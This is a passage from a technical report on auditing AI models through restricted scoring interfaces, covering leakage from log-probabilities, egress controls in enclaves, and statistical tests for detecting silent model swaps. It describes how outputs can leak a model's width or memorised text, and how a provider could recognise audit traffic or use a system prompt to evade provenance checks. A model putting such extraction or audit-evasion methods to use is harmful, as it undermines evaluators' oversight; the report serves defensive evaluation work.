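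Tlaie and Farrell discuss differential privacy, a more formal way of adding noise. It sets the amount of noise so that including or leaving out any one record makes little difference to the distribution of possible results. For an average over 10,000 scores between 0 and 1, one score can move the result by at most 0.0001. A common setting would then add noise of about 0.00014, which is negligible for an accuracy of 75 per cent but 140 times an average probability of 1 in a million. The noise also protects only the records it was designed for, so noise that hides the effect of a single test question doesn't necessarily hide whether a person's file was in the training data.

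Limiting the number of distinct tokens is better than adding noise. The limit protects the hidden dimension without changing any scores, whereas noise strong enough to protect the model would also spoil the measurement of rare outputs.

### Choosing what to return

| Return format | What it allows the evaluator to do | What it can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits at each position | Every calculation on the model's predictions, including ones planned later | Hidden dimension and a version of the final layer after about h prompts; the best material for a copy or for reconstructing prompts |
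| Top-k log-probabilities | Score single-token answers that make the list | Little without logit bias; as much as full logits with it |
| A score for each target token | Multiple choice, perplexity, contamination checks, fixed rare strings | Memorised text; hidden dimension if the evaluator may score thousands of tokens after the same prompt |
| One total per text | The same tests, with less scope for finding errors | Memorised text |
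| Totals rounded to one decimal place | Nearly the same tests | Nearly the same as exact totals |
| Totals with added noise | Averages over many texts, but not the worst prompt | Less per request, though repeats can remove fresh noise |
| Aggregates only | Average perplexity, accuracy, calibration error, contamination p-values | Very little, unless groups overlap |

For most of the tests in this report, one exact total log-probability per text plus the token count is a sensible default. The evaluator can still find prompts with unusual results and check whether the model or a coding mistake caused them.

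Aggregates disclose less but make mistakes harder to notice. If the tokenizer splits one answer in an unexpected way, an average over 10,000 questions will probably look normal. In Trask and colleagues' general design, the enclave sends aggregate metrics to the evaluator. That would not have been enough for AVERI in the Gemini pilot, because its own staff judged the model's answers. One workable arrangement is to return individual totals for a small set of disposable test questions and only aggregates for the secret ones.

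Aggregates also need rules about overlapping groups. Suppose the average log-probability is −5.0000 over 10,000 texts and −4.9991 over the same texts with one removed. Multiplying each average by its number of texts and subtracting gives the removed text's score, about −14. The approved code should therefore not report aggregates for small groups, or for two groups that differ by only a few texts.

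### Pour Demain's interface

Pour Demain, which tested GLM-5.1 in an enclave, has the most developed plan for controlling what information leaves. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described the threats and proposed countermeasures, including bandwidth limits, but ran no experiment. The 2026 paper *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, from the machine-learning conference ICML, turns these ideas into an architecture.

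Its central component is an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard set of functions that give the evaluator analytical signals without revealing the raw weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma list four such functions in Pour Demain's plan:

- copying out activations
- changing activations to see how the model's behaviour responds
- recording which of its specialist sub-networks a model uses for each token
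- calculating how small changes to the input would affect the output

A fixed menu is easier to secure than nnsight but less flexible. Target-token scoring isn't among the four, although it would be simpler to provide than any of them.

Several of these signals disclose more than log-probabilities do. For example, a full set of activations from one layer usually contains as many numbers per token as the model's hidden dimension, or width. A single result therefore reveals the width, which an outsider would otherwise need 67 million scores to find. A provider that grants this access has little reason to ration log-probabilities to hide the width. If the width must stay secret, the provider has to keep the activations on its server and run any probes there.

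The results then pass through what the paper calls a governed egress pipeline, which restricts and monitors exports to limit how much anyone can extract. For log-probabilities, the rules could be short: one total and one token count per text, no more than 100 different tokens after the same prompt, and 5 megabytes overall.

The paper also describes three deployment arrangements that divide trust between the parties differently, so that more providers will agree to take part. In any arrangement, the parties must decide who runs the export filter. A provider that runs it may see the evaluator's results, while an evaluator that runs it could let too much through. Running the filter inside the enclave, with code both sides have approved, avoids both problems.

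| Part of the design | What has been tested |
|---|---|
| Running the model in an enclave | Tested on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model; others have used an enclave with the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Reading activations in an enclave | Tested on GLM-5.1 with the add-on vLLM-Lens |
| Access controls and governance | Demonstrated in the same project, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the platform |
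| Standard instrumentation interface | Designed, but the 2026 paper says it still needs implementation and validation |
| Egress pipeline | Threat analysis only; no reported attempt to get secrets past it |
| Target-token scoring through the interface | No reported test |

The most important of these gaps for a provider is whether the pipeline can stop leaks, and testing this wouldn't require a closed model. Pour Demain could run GLM-5.1 behind the full set of controls and pay an outside team to try to recover its hidden dimension, a planted system prompt and a few planted personal records. Everyone could check the answers afterwards, because the weights are public and the organisers would know what they had planted.

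## Checking that the numbers are true

A provider can return scores that meet the agreed format and every export limit but are still wrong. They may come from a cheaper model or from a version the public never uses. An evaluator should therefore run a few acceptance tests before the main evaluation and repeat the less demanding ones during it.

### What can make a score misleading

The most obvious problem is that the provider may be running a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons a provider might swap models without saying so. A smaller model costs less to run, as does a quantised one, whose weights are stored at lower precision. A busy provider may also send overflow traffic to another model without meaning to deceive anyone.

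Quantised models are hard to spot from their text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of four open models from those of their quantised versions, but they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the models about themselves didn't help either. They could usually name their family and developer, but gave correct technical details less than 5 per cent of the time.

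A hidden system prompt changes the scores without changing the weights. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that xAI's Grok ran with modified system prompts on X in three incidents in 2025, which the company blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. A provider can also return misleading scores without knowing it. The paper also cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that affected 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

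Sampling settings change the reported log-probabilities if the provider applies the settings before computing them. In the pillow example, a temperature of 0.5 would move the log-probability of "leaves" from −3.35 to −6.13, making the word look 16 times less likely. Some services also apply penalties that lower the scores of words already used. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of model substitution, reports that one model developer's own endpoint applied such a penalty by default.

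Tokenisation causes errors that are harder to notice. The provider's software may add a start-of-text marker or drop a leading space, and then score different tokens from the ones the evaluator intended. Comparing token counts catches some of these mistakes. A matching count doesn't identify the model, though, because different models can share a tokeniser. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) warns against treating matching counts as evidence of a common origin.

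### Check the arithmetic

If the interface returns the full distribution, the evaluator should convert every log-probability back to a probability and add them up. The total should be 1, apart from rounding, as it is for the four words in the pillow example. That total would be 1.71 if the provider had used base-10 logarithms by mistake, and about 211 if it had returned raw logits.

Full distributions disclose too much to leave the server routinely, but approved code can add up the probabilities on the server and return only the sum, which should be 1. With a top-k list, the evaluator can check only that the total doesn't exceed 1. With target-token scoring, the evaluator can check that the scores are consistent with each other. For example, the score for "dry leaves" must equal the score for "dry" plus the score for "leaves" after "dry".

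None of these checks catches a wrong temperature, because the softmax produces probabilities that add up to 1 at any temperature. If the interface has a temperature setting, the evaluator should score the same texts at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Log-probabilities defined at a temperature of 1 should be the same at all three settings.

A more thorough check uses a model with public weights. The provider loads a model such as Llama-3.1-8B behind the same endpoint, and the evaluator compares 1,000 of the returned scores with scores it computes locally. Close agreement would show that the code handles tokens and positions correctly, but it would not show which model the provider loads afterwards.

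### Repeat queries to measure the noise

A GPU rounds numbers as it adds them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. The other requests in a batch can change that order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as a primary reason the same prompt gives different results on most commercial services.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities varied when each prompt was run 50 times on four open models, using four kinds of chip and batches of 2 to 16 prompts. About 90 per cent of the tracked probabilities varied by less than 0.01 per cent, while roughly 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, and larger batches increased the variation.

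Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts whether the probability was high or low, so noise affects very small probabilities too. If the logit of a one-in-a-million token rises by 0.1, its probability rises by about 10 per cent. That change is tiny in absolute terms, but it matters to an evaluator who is estimating rare outputs.

The number format also affects how much the probabilities vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on four open models. Across different batch sizes, the probability of the top token varied roughly 5 to 11 times as much in BF16 as in FP16, which keeps more digits. An evaluator should ask which format the provider uses and whether the public service uses the same one.

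To measure noise, an evaluator can reasonably score 50 texts 50 times each over several days, including some long texts and some very unlikely ones. The evaluator then calculates the standard deviation of each text's scores. With N repeats, the relative error of that estimate is about 1/√(2(N − 1)), which is 10 per cent for 50 repeats and 24 per cent for 10.

The result limits how small a difference the main evaluation can detect. If one total has a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so a gap of 0.1 between single measurements can't be distinguished from noise.

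A spread of exactly zero also needs an explanation. It may be genuine, since *Stochastic CHAOS* describes systems that give identical results at any batch size. But the provider may be returning stored scores, which could hide a change of model. The evaluator should ask the provider which it is and have any storage of scores switched off.

### Compare claimed probabilities with samples

If a model really assigns a token a probability of 2 per cent, it should write that token about once in every 50 attempts. The evaluator can test this by sending the same prompt many times and counting. For a claimed probability p and n samples:

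expected hits = n × p

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

If an output has a claimed probability of 2 per cent, it should appear about 100 times in 5,000 samples, with a standard deviation of 9.9. The count should fall between roughly 80 and 120 about 95 per cent of the time. If the true probability were 3 per cent, the count would almost always be above 120. A true probability of 2.2 per cent would usually pass, so the test reliably detects only large errors.

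Testing one token isn't enough, and testing several requires wider limits, because on average one in 20 correct claims would fall outside its 95 per cent range. For 20 tokens at 2 per cent each, a range of about 70 to 130 occurrences of each token keeps the overall risk of a false alarm near 5 per cent.

The sampling must use a temperature of 1, with penalties and cut-offs switched off. The evaluator shouldn't assume that the service applies these settings, because *API-TAIL* found endpoints that didn't use the requested temperature.

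*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated token probabilities in the same way with at most 16 samples per text. That was enough for its purpose of roughly ranking texts by probability. An acceptance test checks the values themselves, so it needs thousands of samples. At 100 requests a minute, 5,000 samples take 50 minutes.

An evaluator can't directly check the probability of a one-in-a-million sentence by counting how often the whole sentence appears, but can check it one token at a time if the interface will continue a supplied text. In the earlier example of 12 tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, the evaluator supplies the sentence up to each token and draws 5,000 continuations. This takes 60,000 samples instead of hundreds of millions, and measures the probability of the whole sentence to within about 10 per cent. The method fails if one of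 the tokens is itself very rare.

Agreement between scores and samples shows that both describe the same distribution, but they will also agree if the provider has put the wrong model behind the endpoint.

### Compare the endpoint with the public product

An endpoint built for an evaluator may differ from the one customers use, so the evaluator should test them against each other. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., ICLR 2026) presents the best-tested method for cases where the public interface returns top-k log-probabilities.

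The method sends the single letter "x" to both endpoints, asks for one token of output and records the log-probabilities that come back. After repeating this, typically ten times per endpoint, it averages each token's log-probability and compares the averages. With a(i) and b(i) for the average log-probability of token i at the two endpoints, and m for the number of tokens seen, the statistic is:

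S = (1/m) × Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

Suppose "clothes" averages −0.35 at one endpoint and −0.41 at the other, and "towels" averages −1.35 and −1.21. The differences are 0.06 and 0.14, so S is 0.10. The method tests whether this is more than noise by shuffling all the responses into two random groups many times and counting how often the groups differ by at least as much. An evaluator with target-token scoring can ask for the tokens that appeared in the public list.

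Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five open models. It scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.878 for a test based on multiple-choice questions and 0.670 for a test that compares samples of text. The smallest change it detected reliably was one step of fine-tuning on a single example. It also detected the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights. All three methods did poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning.

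Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for the multiple-choice test and $146 for the text comparison.

They also ran the method on 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months, including proprietary models from OpenAI and xAI. It flagged 37 likely changes, of which 34 affected open-weight models and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

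The method is so sensitive that it can't distinguish a new chip from a new model, which is a drawback when the two endpoints run on different hardware. In their monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues ignored any shift with S below 1. An evaluator should likewise set a minimum shift size in advance, and make sure both endpoints put the same system prompt and formatting around the letter "x".

### When the public product returns only text

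Claude and GPT-6 Astra return no log-probabilities, so the evaluator has to compare text. The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues does this cheaply by looking for prompts where the two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two, and even a slight change to the model can stop the switching. The evaluator finds a few such prompts, records 50 answers to each, and later checks whether the same tokens still appear.

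With five prompts and three new answers to each, this method scored 0.90 on altered open models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. The method requires access to the first token the model writes, so it failed on two endpoints with hidden reasoning. It would probably fail on GPT-6 Astra for the same reason.

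A provider could also use the right model for most requests and a cheaper one for the rest. *API-TAIL* looks for this pattern by scoring ordinary responses under the claimed model:

1. For each response, it adds up how surprising the tokens were, subtracts the surprise the model would expect from its own writing, and divides by the standard deviation.
2. It finds the temperature at which the average of these scores is closest to zero, which removes the effect of settings that shift every response.
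3. It counts the responses that still score above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

On 26 endpoints that the study treated as honest, the false alarm rate stayed below 7 per cent. When a substitute model wrote 10 per cent of 200 responses, the method detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 tests. But under typical user settings, it never detected an older release of the same model served from the developer's own platform.

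*API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, which a regulator testing a closed model won't have. The regulator could instead collect responses from the public product and score them through its own endpoint. That endpoint would also have to return the expected surprise and its variance. This adaptation is untested and would work only with reasoning switched off.

### Tracing where a model came from

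Some evaluators will want to know whether a provider's model derives from another, for example whether a supposedly original model is a fine-tuned copy of an open one. Kim and Lee's study for ICML 2026, *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, examines how much an outsider can learn from ordinary responses that include one log-probability per token.

In a test on 182 variants from six model families, the measure separated a model's descendants from other members of the same family with an AUROC of 0.85 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen non-descendant, so these results range from good to perfect. The signal disappeared when log-probabilities were unavailable.

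The measure couldn't identify which descendant was running, and it failed when the provider used a system prompt designed to defeat it. Since providers control their system prompts, a dishonest provider could evade the measure with almost no effort. Kim and Lee call such evidence "triage", a way to decide which cases deserve a closer look, and say it isn't strong enough for enforcement.

An evaluator who chooses the prompts can still test a model using only its text output. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* did this with more than 600 models. It identified 80 to 90 per cent of the models that were derived from another, and 90 to 95 per cent of its identifications were correct. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

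### A provider that recognises the test

All these tests assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. Cai and colleagues describe how it could treat them differently. Its software could recognise questions from a known benchmark and answer them with the genuine model, returning that model's log-probabilities, while customers get the cheaper one. It could also use the genuine model more often when a pattern of requests looks like an audit.

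An evaluator can make it harder for a provider to switch models during an audit by buying access through ordinary accounts, writing new prompts and mixing them with everyday requests. *Trust from afar*, another 2026 ICML paper, found on GPT-2 that the choice of questions mattered more for detection than the kind of change. A system that switched models to pass one type of question was detected at the first mixed set. The paper still concludes that no statistical test can rule out switching during an audit.

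The problem is worse on an endpoint built for the evaluator, because every request there is part of a test. A provider that could read the prompts might run the right model and then lower the log-probability it reports for one harmful sentence. Token-by-token sampling would expose this unless the provider changed the samples to match. Using an enclave to hide the prompts from the provider is a better defence.

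### What attestation adds

A signed hardware report closes part of this gap by showing which software ran. If its fingerprints cover the weights, it also shows which model file ran, so a provider can't switch models during the test without changing the report.

However, the fingerprint only identifies a file and doesn't show that customers use the same one. Public comparison tests can support that claim, but the provider may treat the public requests differently too. Schnabl and colleagues describe a stronger check, in which the public service also runs in an enclave. *Trust from afar* proposes zero-knowledge proofs, but these also don't show that customers use the same model if the provider supplies them only for the test.

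| Question | What statistical tests can show | What attestation can show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score calculated correctly? | Yes, for an open model behind the same endpoint | Which code ran, but not whether it is correct |
| Did the model change during the test? | Most changes, if the provider isn't hiding them | Yes, if the report covers the weights |
| Was there a hidden system prompt? | A difference from the public product | Yes, if the report covers the prompt and settings |
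| Do customers get the same model? | Supporting evidence only | Only if the public service is attested too |

Until public services offer attestation, the evaluator has to rely partly on the provider's word. The evaluator should get a statement, signed by the provider, that the tested version is the one on sale, with any differences listed. In the EU, the Commission can demand this statement under Article 91.

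### The record to keep

Another evaluator should be able to repeat the test without asking the original team what it did. Some of the research described here sets a good example. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from about 120 one-token answers with an error rate of 10.6 per cent, published every prompt, every raw response and the serving details for each. *API-TAIL* fixed its thresholds before scoring any of its collected responses, so the results couldn't influence them.

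| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact text sent, including spaces, and the token count | A single space can change the tokens |
| Model identifier, and the fingerprint of the weights if available | Product names can outlast the models behind them |
| Endpoint, account type, date and time of every request | Shows whether a result came from the public or the special service |
| Temperature, cut-offs, penalties, reasoning setting and system prompt | Each can change a score or a sample |
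| Number format, chip type and serving software, as stated by the provider | Helps to explain small differences |
| Every value returned, unrounded, with errors and refusals | Lets others recalculate the result and look for missing data |
| Scoring code, with the versions of all its software | Updates can change how a library handles text |
| Thresholds and planned comparisons, dated before the test | Shows that nobody chose them to fit the results |
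| Attestation reports and the provider's signed statements | Lets others check the signatures and hold the provider to its claims |

If the questions are secret, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file before the test and keep the file private. An auditor who later receives the file can confirm that nobody has altered it. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise someone could guess a short question and check the guess against the fingerprint. The evaluator should also publish a small set of harmless texts with their scores, so that anyone with access to the endpoint can check whether it still gives the same scores.

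Even a perfect record is of little use once the provider has deleted the model, so the access agreement should require the provider to keep the tested weights and serving software for a fixed period that is long enough for an appeal or a second evaluation.
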